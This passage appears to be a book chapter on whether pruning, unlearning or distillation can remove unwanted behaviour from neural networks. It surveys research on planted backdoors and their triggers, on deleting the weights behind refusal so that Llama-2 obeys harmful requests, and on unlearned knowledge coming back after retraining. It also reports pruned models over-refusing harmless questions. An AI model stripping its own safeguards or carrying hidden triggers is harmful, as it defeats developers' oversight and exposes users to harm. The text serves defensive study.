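A small weight passes on little of its input, so deleting it should do little harm. But Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued in 1990 that size is not the same as importance. They estimated how much the training error would rise without the weight. Changing a weight u by a small amount d changes the error by roughly

g·d + h·d²/2

where g is the slope of the error with respect to u, and h is its curvature (the second derivative). Once training has settled, the slope is close to zero. Deleting the weight means that d = −u, which leaves

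saliency = h·u²/2

"Optimal Brain Damage" describes pruning a network with 2,578 adjustable numbers that recognised handwritten zip-code digits. After about 60 per cent of the numbers were deleted and the rest retrained, the network's errors on training and test digits were almost the same as before. The paper's formula for predicting the damage assumes that the damage from several deletions is the sum of the damage from each one. Without retraining, this held for roughly the first 800 deletions. After that the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the deletions interacted.

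Hassibi and Stork took the interactions into account in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1992). They compared the three methods on a small network trained to compute exclusive or, and only their method deleted the correct weights every time.

Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large language model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score, Wanda:

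Wanda score = |w|·‖x‖

Here x is the input that the weight multiplies, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of x² over a sample of text (the calibration data). The method compares each weight only with the others that feed the same unit, and it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

### Scoring h3 and h4

The table shows the three scores for the output weights of the four-unit network, with inputs spread evenly over the domain. Error is the mean squared difference from the original output. The Wanda scores use the average of the squares instead of the sum, which doesn't affect their order.

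| Unit | Magnitude | Saliency | Wanda score | Largest change in y if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | 10 | 0.00083 | 0.029 | 1.0 |

An engineer who deletes half of these weights, by saliency or by Wanda score, deletes those of h3 and h4. The first deletion is exact, because h3 is dead. The second is not. Plotted over its corner of the square, h4 forms a pyramid with a base area of 0.005 and a height of 0.1, so deleting it changes y on average by

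10 · (0.005 · 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.0017

The average value of y is about 0.69, so this is a change of roughly a quarter of one per cent. But at x1 = x2 = 1, y falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If y sets the flow of coolant to two batteries, as in the earlier example, the flow drops by 40 per cent when both batteries are hottest.

Units h2 and h4 can each change y by up to 1.0, but h4's saliency is a hundred times smaller than h2's because h4 acts so rarely. If the calibration sample included no inputs from h4's corner, like the hundred random tests earlier, h4 would score exactly zero, the same as the dead unit.

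The magnitude of the output weights is no better a guide. Pruning the smallest weights first would keep h4, which has the largest, but the other three tie, so the dead unit is no more likely to be removed than h1, which matters most. Even h4's larger output weight depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If an engineer multiplied h4's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divided its output weight by 10, y would stay the same, but all four output weights would tie.

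### Pruning without retraining

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values and trained only those. The smaller network could match the full one's accuracy, which suggested that most of the connections had never been necessary to reach it. But the method requires training a network several times, which is too expensive for most people to do with a large language model.

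Later work therefore tried to prune finished models in one step. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that 30 to 50 per cent of the weights in pretrained transformers could be removed without retraining. Within that range, plain magnitude pruning did as well as the lottery ticket methods, but beyond a sharp threshold performance collapsed. Pruning seems to harm larger language models more. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B by magnitude, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 46.9 per cent. With Wanda, it fell to 54.2. But the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell only from 67.1 to 67.0 with Wanda.

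SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, works through a model layer by layer and tries to keep each layer's output on the calibration data close to the original. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, give its score for a weight w as

error = w²/[H⁻¹]

where H is a table of how strongly the layer's inputs vary together, and the square brackets pick out the entry of its inverse that belongs to w. If all the inputs were unrelated, this would be the square of the Wanda score. After deleting a weight, SparseGPT also adjusts others in the layer to make up for the loss.

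That repair reduces the average error but changes the output on more inputs, whereas removing dead code should change it on none. Suppose the engineer deletes h4 and adjusts the other output weights by the same principle. The weight of h1 rises from 1 to about 1.007, and that of h2 falls to about 0.993. At x1 = x2 = 1, y is then 1.51, hardly closer to 2.5 than before. Deleting h4 alone changed y on only 0.5 per cent of the domain, but the repaired network differs slightly from the original on about 94 per cent of it.

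Lee and colleagues tested pruning on recent models with harder tasks than the 2023 experiments used. The table shows their scores for Qwen3-32B. They pruned only the feed-forward layers, so the percentages refer to those layers. For the 50 per cent versions, they had to delete two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that current chips can exploit. Their own method, SpenseGPT+, prunes some regions with SparseGPT and leaves others intact.

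| Method | Weights deleted | Mathematics | Science questions | Following instructions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.56 | 65.49 | 85.46 | 60.19 | 71.68 |
| Wanda | 50% | 6.67 | 15.49 | 49.85 | 3.81 | 18.96 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 68.89 | 53.71 | 75.42 | 43.05 | 60.27 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 25% | 76.67 | 66.83 | 81.83 | 57.71 | 70.76 |

Pruning LLaMA-2-70B with Wanda in the same two-in-four pattern had lowered its score by only three points. Both the models and the tests differ, but whether half of a language model is redundant clearly depends on what people ask it to do.

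At 25 per cent, the average fell by less than one point. Instruction following fell by 3.6 points, but higher mathematics and science scores partly offset this in the average. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) deletes larger structures instead of scattered weights and reports a similar pattern on easier tests. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 72.1 to 71.1 at 20 per cent and to 66.5 at 50 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 2.4 points at 20 per cent.

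### Equal scores, different answers

Even when accuracy stays the same, a pruned network may classify different inputs correctly. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of magnitude pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy, and the test images for which the 30 networks' most common answer changed.

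| Weights deleted | Overall accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The 30 per cent row is weak evidence. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 50 of them by chance. Merely storing the weights with 16 bits each affected 58 classes and 2,019 images, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain most of the effect in that row. Such variation cannot explain the 372 classes affected at 70 per cent pruning, where overall accuracy had fallen by less than two points. The losses were also more concentrated than the gains, with a few classes accounting for most of the lost accuracy.

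In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a network they could prune before its accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point, retraining the surviving weights after each round. The image classifier VGG16 could lose 98 per cent of its weights when tested on ordinary photographs, but only about 81 per cent on average when the photographs had noise, blur, bad weather and similar corruptions. The limit fell from 86 to 64 per cent for ResNet18, but only from 98 to 96 for WRN16-8. Under some kinds of noise, a small network could lose almost no weights. An engineer who tested the heavily pruned VGG16 only on clean photographs would wrongly conclude that the missing weights had done nothing.

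Training on corrupted images recovered much of what was lost, but Liebenwein and colleagues suspect that this works only for corruptions resembling those in the training set. They advise against pruning at all if the inputs may shift unexpectedly.

Language models show a similar effect. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. As they deleted more weights, accuracy barely changed, but the share of answers that switched between right and wrong rose steadily.

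Their explanation is that a model's wrong answers tend to be less certain than its right ones and so change more easily. The evidence for this comes mainly from models with rounded weights. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B, 6.0 per cent of the right answers and 14.6 per cent of the wrong ones changed. If such a model started with 500 right answers out of 1,000, it would lose 30 of them, and 73 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 73 became right, it would gain about 24. Accuracy would fall by 0.6 percentage points, although 54 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

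Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between models and their compressed versions, again mostly with rounded weights. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined single tokens instead of whole answers in 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. Some copies were pruned with SparseGPT, Wanda or magnitude pruning, and others had random noise added to their weights. When two copies' probabilities differed equally from the original's, their preferred next token changed about equally often, whichever method had produced them. A method that deleted only unused weights would have changed no tokens. Felicio counted the changes but did not measure their effect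 on the models' abilities, so a pruned model could still have lost one ability more than another.

### Single weights that matter enormously

At the other extreme, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting one particular weight among the billions in Llama-7B ruins the model.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
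| Original | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" deleted | 35.14 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.22 | 6.08 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size does not explain its importance. The super weight sits in an early layer and multiplies an unusually large input, producing an enormous value that skip connections carry through the rest of the model. Restoring that value alone recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

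Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion on five models for which Yu's team had published or could supply coordinates, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so a badly damaged model can still score fairly well on such a test. In five further models they deleted the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but in those models they did not search for the large internal values that had led Yu and colleagues to the others. The result is better evidence that size is a poor way to find super weights. Whole modules can be as critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pruning a very small number of experts sharply reduces the quality of a model's output.

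These results rule out the claim that all weights contribute by similar amounts, since deleting one weight did far more damage than deleting 7,000 others together. They do not refute the weaker claim that every weight contributes something, because deleting the 7,000 still lowered performance by 0.9 points. A super weight also does not behave like a removable function, since deleting it damages nearly everything the model does. Defenders of distributed representation would expect such widespread damage from deleting a shared part, but not from deleting one so small.

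Pruning also makes it harder to say what "unused" means for a single weight. Suppose an engineer splits h1 into two identical units, each with an output weight of 0.5. The engineer can remove either unit without changing the network's output by doubling the other's output weight, but can't remove both. The network therefore has one more unit than it needs, but there is no fact about which of the two is the extra one.

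### What a developer could claim afterwards

A developer who has pruned a network can say how many weights were removed and that those connections can no longer affect the output. The smaller network may also be easier for a solver to analyse. But it is a different network, so test results for the original do not carry over, especially if the remaining weights have also changed. SparseGPT changes them during pruning, and some developers change them afterwards through distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model compressed by pruning followed by distillation.

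The developer could also make a statistical claim that the average accuracy has not changed by more than a stated margin m. Singh gives the number of test questions this takes, for a common standard of evidence and assuming that the true difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)·√p/m)²

Here p is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. On MMLU, p was typically 0.14, so showing equivalence within a margin of two percentage points takes about 2,160 questions. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none had stated a margin in advance. Even a valid claim would cover only average accuracy, and the two models would still disagree on about one question in seven.

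For a small ReLU network, a solver could instead find the largest change a deletion causes anywhere in the domain. It would return 1.0 for deleting h4, and an engineer could then decide whether a change that large is acceptable for the application.

None of these claims identifies a function that pruning removed. When the team deletes the mode 2 branch from the pump program, they can name what they removed and show that no requirement needed it, whereas someone who prunes a quarter of a language model has only a list of positions in tables of numbers. *RAZOR* (2026), a paper on pruning experts, warns that deleting them can alter safety-related responses even when overall performance holds up, and recommends testing for safety separately.

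### Whether a smaller network has less room for unwanted functions

People who favour pruning for safety can reply that they do not need to name the functions. A network with fewer weights can store less, so it should have less room for behaviour nobody asked for. Le Cun and colleagues made an early version of this argument when they wrote that networks with too many weights for their training data generalise poorly. Their network became slightly more accurate after pruning. Hassibi and Stork pruned an English-pronunciation network to 1,560 weights, where earlier researchers had used 18,000, and reported better generalisation.

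Some recent work also supports this. Hooker and colleagues asked people to examine a sample of the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed. About 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of other images, so some of what the pruned networks lost may have been mistakes in the data. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a language model judge rated mathematical reasoning slightly higher after Wanda removed 20 per cent of the weights (2.63 instead of 2.50 in one setting). *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that pruning aimed at safety made Llama-2 resist harmful requests more often, but results for another model, Vicuna, were mixed.

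But pruned networks also forgot images that were not mistakes. About 44 per cent of the forgotten images involved telling apart closely related categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of other images. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms performance on rare cases in general. They also found that pruned networks were more sensitive to corrupted images. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that the apparently excess capacity helps a network handle unfamiliar inputs.

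An unwanted function may also need very little room. h4 takes only four numbers, and a language model with 32 billion parameters still has 24 billion after losing a quarter of them. Deletion can also add behaviour. In the landing example, setting one unit to zero made the runway reading depend on the hangar. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports that pruning a language model can bring out unwanted behaviour it did not show before.

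The argument from capacity also assumes that pruning removes unwanted functions early. Saliency and Wanda scores depend on how much a weight affects the error or the output over the sample, regardless of whether anyone wanted that effect. The scores would therefore be the same whether deleting h4 removed a fault learned from a few wrong flow values or a safeguard that provides emergency cooling.

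## Whether unwanted behaviour sits in parts that can be removed

Pruning scores don't distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour, so an engineer who wants to remove one behaviour has to find the parts that produce it. Those parts must also be separate enough from the rest of the network to delete. Researchers have looked for such parts in networks with planted backdoors, where they know exactly what should disappear, and in language models that picked up unwanted abilities during ordinary training.

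### Removing a planted backdoor

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested a defence on three networks with backdoors. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recogniser misheard digits when a noise pattern was present, and a traffic sign reader failed on signs with a sticky note on them. Earlier research had found that such triggers activate units that are dormant on ordinary inputs, so the defence starts with the quietest units:

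1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer, where each unit applies one small filter across the whole input.
2. Delete units in order, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
3. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean inputs.

| Network | Backdoor success, no defence | After retraining only | After Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy before and after Fine-Pruning |
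|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

For traffic signs, "success" is the relative loss of accuracy on marked signs. After Fine-Pruning, the network's accuracy on marked signs was about 62 per cent, up from under 1 per cent but still below its 87 per cent accuracy on clean signs.

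Retraining alone left two of the backdoors largely working because training hardly changes silent units. Deleting the quiet units first gets round this.

The first units that Liu and colleagues deleted responded to neither clean nor marked inputs. The next ones responded only to marked inputs, and the rest contributed to the network's normal task. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when deletion has moved from the unused units to the backdoor units, because accuracy on clean inputs stays about the same while either group is being deleted. The backdoors stopped working only after the researchers had deleted 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's units.

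The method also deletes any other rare behaviour. The average output of h4 over its input domain is about 0.00017, compared with 0.17 for h2 and 0.52 for h1, so the method would remove h4 right after the dead h3. If the clean data included no pair of very hot batteries, removing h4 wouldn't lower accuracy, and retraining wouldn't restore the extra coolant.

Backdoors can also share units with normal behaviour, in which case deleting quiet units does not single them out.

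Later defences have the same difficulty with unknown triggers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six strategies for pruning attention heads without using the trigger. One based on gradients worked best against triggers hidden in sentence structure, while two others worked better against triggers in writing style, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which strategy to choose. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) treats a backdoor as a direction in the network's activity instead of a set of units, and changes the weights to remove that direction. This method would suit something like the hangar response in the landing example, which was spread across two units.

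A backdoor may also remain in a network after it stops working. According to *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), networks cleaned by current methods quickly regained their backdoors after retraining on a very small number of triggered inputs. Networks that had never had the backdoor resisted the same retraining, as did networks cleaned using real triggered inputs with correct labels, which defenders seldom have.

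### Choosing units by what they do

Language models learn many skills that no developer chose individually. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove one skill at a time by comparing each unit's activity on two sets of text:

score = A(unwanted)/(A(other) + ε)

A is the unit's average absolute output on a set of text, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In their main experiments they deleted the 2 per cent of feed-forward units with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated.

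Suppose an engineer applies this score to the four-unit network, with ε = 0.001. The unwanted set is the corner where h4 acts, and the other set is the rest of the domain.

| Unit | Average output in the corner | Average output elsewhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.43 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| h2 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | 0.033 | 0 | 33 |

The score is far higher for h4 than for the others and is zero for the dead h3, whereas saliency and Wanda scores had ranked both h3 and h4 at the bottom. But the engineer had to know already that the corner mattered in order to collect examples from it.

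The separation was less clean in real models. In a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, Pochinkov and Schoots could reduce accuracy at predicting computer code by about 35 per cent while reducing accuracy on other text by 5 per cent. When they reduced accuracy on code by 80 per cent, accuracy on other text fell by 20 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than programming was from ordinary writing.

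Toxic outputs were easier to remove. The researchers deleted 6.5 per cent of the attention units in GPT-2 Large, and the share of toxic outputs fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, deleting 0.5 per cent of the feed-forward units and 0.5 per cent of the attention units cut the share of toxic outputs from 1.5 per cent to zero and lowered the MMLU score from 33.6 to 33.0.

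Skills were easier to separate in OPT and Galactica, which were trained with dropout, than in Pythia, which was trained without it. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots had expected it to make skills harder to separate. The models differ in other ways too, so dropout may not be the cause. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning removes a skill more thoroughly than other methods do, but they did not test whether retraining would bring it back.

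### The weights behind refusal and harmful answers

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that two Llama-2-chat models rely on to refuse harmful requests. Developers want this behaviour and train chat models to show it, but the experiment still tests whether a behaviour is located in particular weights.

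Researchers scored every weight for its importance to refusals and to ordinary instructions, then deleted those that mattered only for refusals. With less than 3 per cent of its weights deleted, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with nearly all the harmful test requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58 per cent but stayed above 50 per cent. Guessing would score about 37 per cent on these tests, so the loss is larger than it looks. Removing directions instead of individual weights also weakened refusals, and required changing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix. One model altered this way complied with 71 per cent of the harmful requests and kept its accuracy of 58 per cent.

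When the researchers deleted the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those also used to follow ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. Refusal therefore depends partly on weights specific to it and partly on weights the model needs for nearly everything.

Wei and colleagues also tried to protect refusal by freezing the weights they had identified and then retraining the model on harmless examples. With two-thirds of the weights frozen, retraining on 100 examples still raised compliance with harmful requests to 89 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when nothing was frozen. They suggest that retraining created new routes around the frozen weights. Freezing the weights that a behaviour depends on in the finished network therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will survive further training.

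In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how models produce harmful answers once an attacker has bypassed their refusals. They deleted weights that supported such answers and were not among the most important for ordinary ones. Deleting between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers. Deleting random weights of similar size, or the weights ranked just below those deleted, did not have the same effect. Deleting weights found with examples of one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

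Among the general abilities, instruction following suffered most. The pruned models also refused too often, including when asked a harmless question about money. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and retraining on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that they had disrupted the models' ability to produce these answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. When they tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, they couldn't separate it from other abilities.

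The deleted weights were necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that kept only those weights collapsed. They were much easier to separate after safety training than before it, and in a series of OLMo-3 checkpoints, separation grew gradually as this training went on. Safety training, like the sparse training that produced small circuits, seems to have made a behaviour more local.

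### Testing whether a capability is gone

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose knowledge or skills. Most evaluations count how many questions the model answers correctly, but a low score could mean either that the information is gone or that the model still contains it and no longer outputs it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

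I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn them all. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and questioned it about 157 others. The retraining could not teach the model those 157 answers, so any that came back must have survived in the weights. They measured

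recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, another trains it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disturbs its internal activity on unwanted text. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one experiment, RMU was so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, but retraining still recovered much of the information it was meant to remove.

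The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added in a short extra round of training. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so a rate below 35 per cent is about what complete removal would produce. Removal may therefore be possible for recently added facts, and developers who test an unlearning method only on such facts may overestimate how well it works.

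A high recovery rate proves that information survived, but information may also have survived when the rate is low. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining might miss facts if the network stored each one in a different place. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some programming tasks would teach the model to do others.

Two later papers report unlearning that resists retraining better. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the unlearned data. With their best method, the answers remained about as hard to extract as from a model that had never seen them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step called MCU to existing methods and reports lower accuracy after retraining on biology, cybersecurity and historical dates, with little effect on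 general ability. These results are evidence against the idea that unlearning can only suppress knowledge without removing it, although each paper tested only particular kinds of retraining and a more persistent attacker might recover more.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer a reason why silencing is so much easier. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in a sequence and use them to predict what came next. The time needed to silence a rule was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), while the time needed to lose the internal representation was proportional to 1/η². Halving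 the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then on only one.

### A capability without a proven switch

A silenced capability resembles deactivated code because it stays in the product but does not normally run. But it lacks the mechanism that DO-178C requires to prevent accidental activation. In the pump program, an engineer can find the test `mode == 2` and check everything that could set the mode to 2. Unlearning adjusts weights until the capability stops appearing in tests, but nobody can identify the condition that keeps it inactive or list what would reactivate it.

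Ordinary changes to a prompt can recover some of the information that unlearning was meant to remove. Deeb and Roger cite a 2024 study by Lynch and colleagues in which changing the format of the questions was enough. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), earlier turns of a conversation also brought some of it back. Stronger unlearning reduced this effect, but the paper attributes the improvement to more rigid behaviour rather than deeper removal.

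Later training can also bring back suppressed behaviour, even if the training has nothing to do with the subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten answers after training on sentences with the same form but about different people or things. In an aircraft, a routine update might therefore reactivate a capability even if the new data contained no unwanted material. Freezing the weights after approval would prevent this, but an unusual input could still trigger the behaviour.

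### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

If engineers can't find every trace of an unwanted function in a program, they can write a new program that does only what the old one is supposed to do. They can do something similar with a network through distillation, which means training a new network, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that training a model to imitate one without an unwanted skill isn't enough to remove that skill. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. When they then trained all three on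 Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

Before retraining, the formerly bilingual model and the random student had almost the same outputs on the tested text, so comparing outputs would not have revealed that the formerly bilingual model still held much of what it needed for Korean.

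A developer usually has no model that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model. Students that started from random weights and imitated this teacher kept the wanted skills and were much slower to relearn the unwanted ones. To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the old network instead of starting afresh. Their method, UNDO, has three steps:

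1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an existing unlearning method.
2. Make a copy and damage all its weights, using θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·β·N, where N is random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one until it has recovered the wanted skills.

With α = 0 there is no damage, and with α = β = 1 the copy starts from random weights. Larger values of α made the unwanted skill harder to relearn but made the repair longer. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, while filtering would have needed them for all of it.

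Liu and colleagues anticipated the second step in 2018, when they suggested adding noise to a backdoored network before retraining it. They reasoned that enough noise must erase any backdoor, because retraining would then amount to training from scratch.

UNDO worked less well when Lee and colleagues used it on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its average MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. A longer repair might recover more of the lost ability but would take much more computation.

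The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment, one teacher kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division right. Its student resisted relearning less than a better teacher's student did. A student will also learn any unwanted behaviour that the first step does not suppress and that appears in the text used for the third. A team rewriting a program can work from its requirements, but a student network learns from examples of the old network's behaviour.

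### Finding behaviour that nobody has named

Whether an unwanted behaviour is confined to a small part of a network seems to depend on how the network acquired it. Some planted backdoors occupy units that do little else, and safety training can concentrate the production of harmful answers in a tiny share of the weights. But an engineer can't assume that a behaviour is local just because it is easy to name. Programming overlaps with general language ability, Python overlaps more with other programming, and Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate factual knowledge at all.

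In nearly all these experiments, the researchers also began with examples of what they wanted to remove, such as toxic comments, code, harmful answers or a list of facts. Methods such as gradient routing, which put a capability into chosen weights during training, need labelled examples too. Fine-Pruning doesn't, but it removes parts because they are rarely used, so it would delete an emergency response as readily as a backdoor.

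*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors and removed one at a time to see whether this affected the rest. If removing one reliably weakened the others, a developer could plant a backdoor and then remove it to weaken others that nobody had found. This would still be a weak guarantee against behaviours that work differently from the planted one.

An engineer could instead give examples only of what the network should keep. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a language model to retain one chosen domain and forget everything else. This is closer to the aviation procedure, in which engineers start from the requirements and question whatever the requirements don't account for. However, the paper reports that further training can undo the forgetting, which suggests that harmful capabilities were suppressed rather than erased. Training a model from random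 weights on only the chosen domain didn't work either, because the model failed to learn basic language. The method therefore needs a network that has already learned far more than the task requires.

It also can't remove a fault inside the chosen domain, such as the sparse network's mistake with long nested lists, because examples of short lists would preserve the averaging that causes it.
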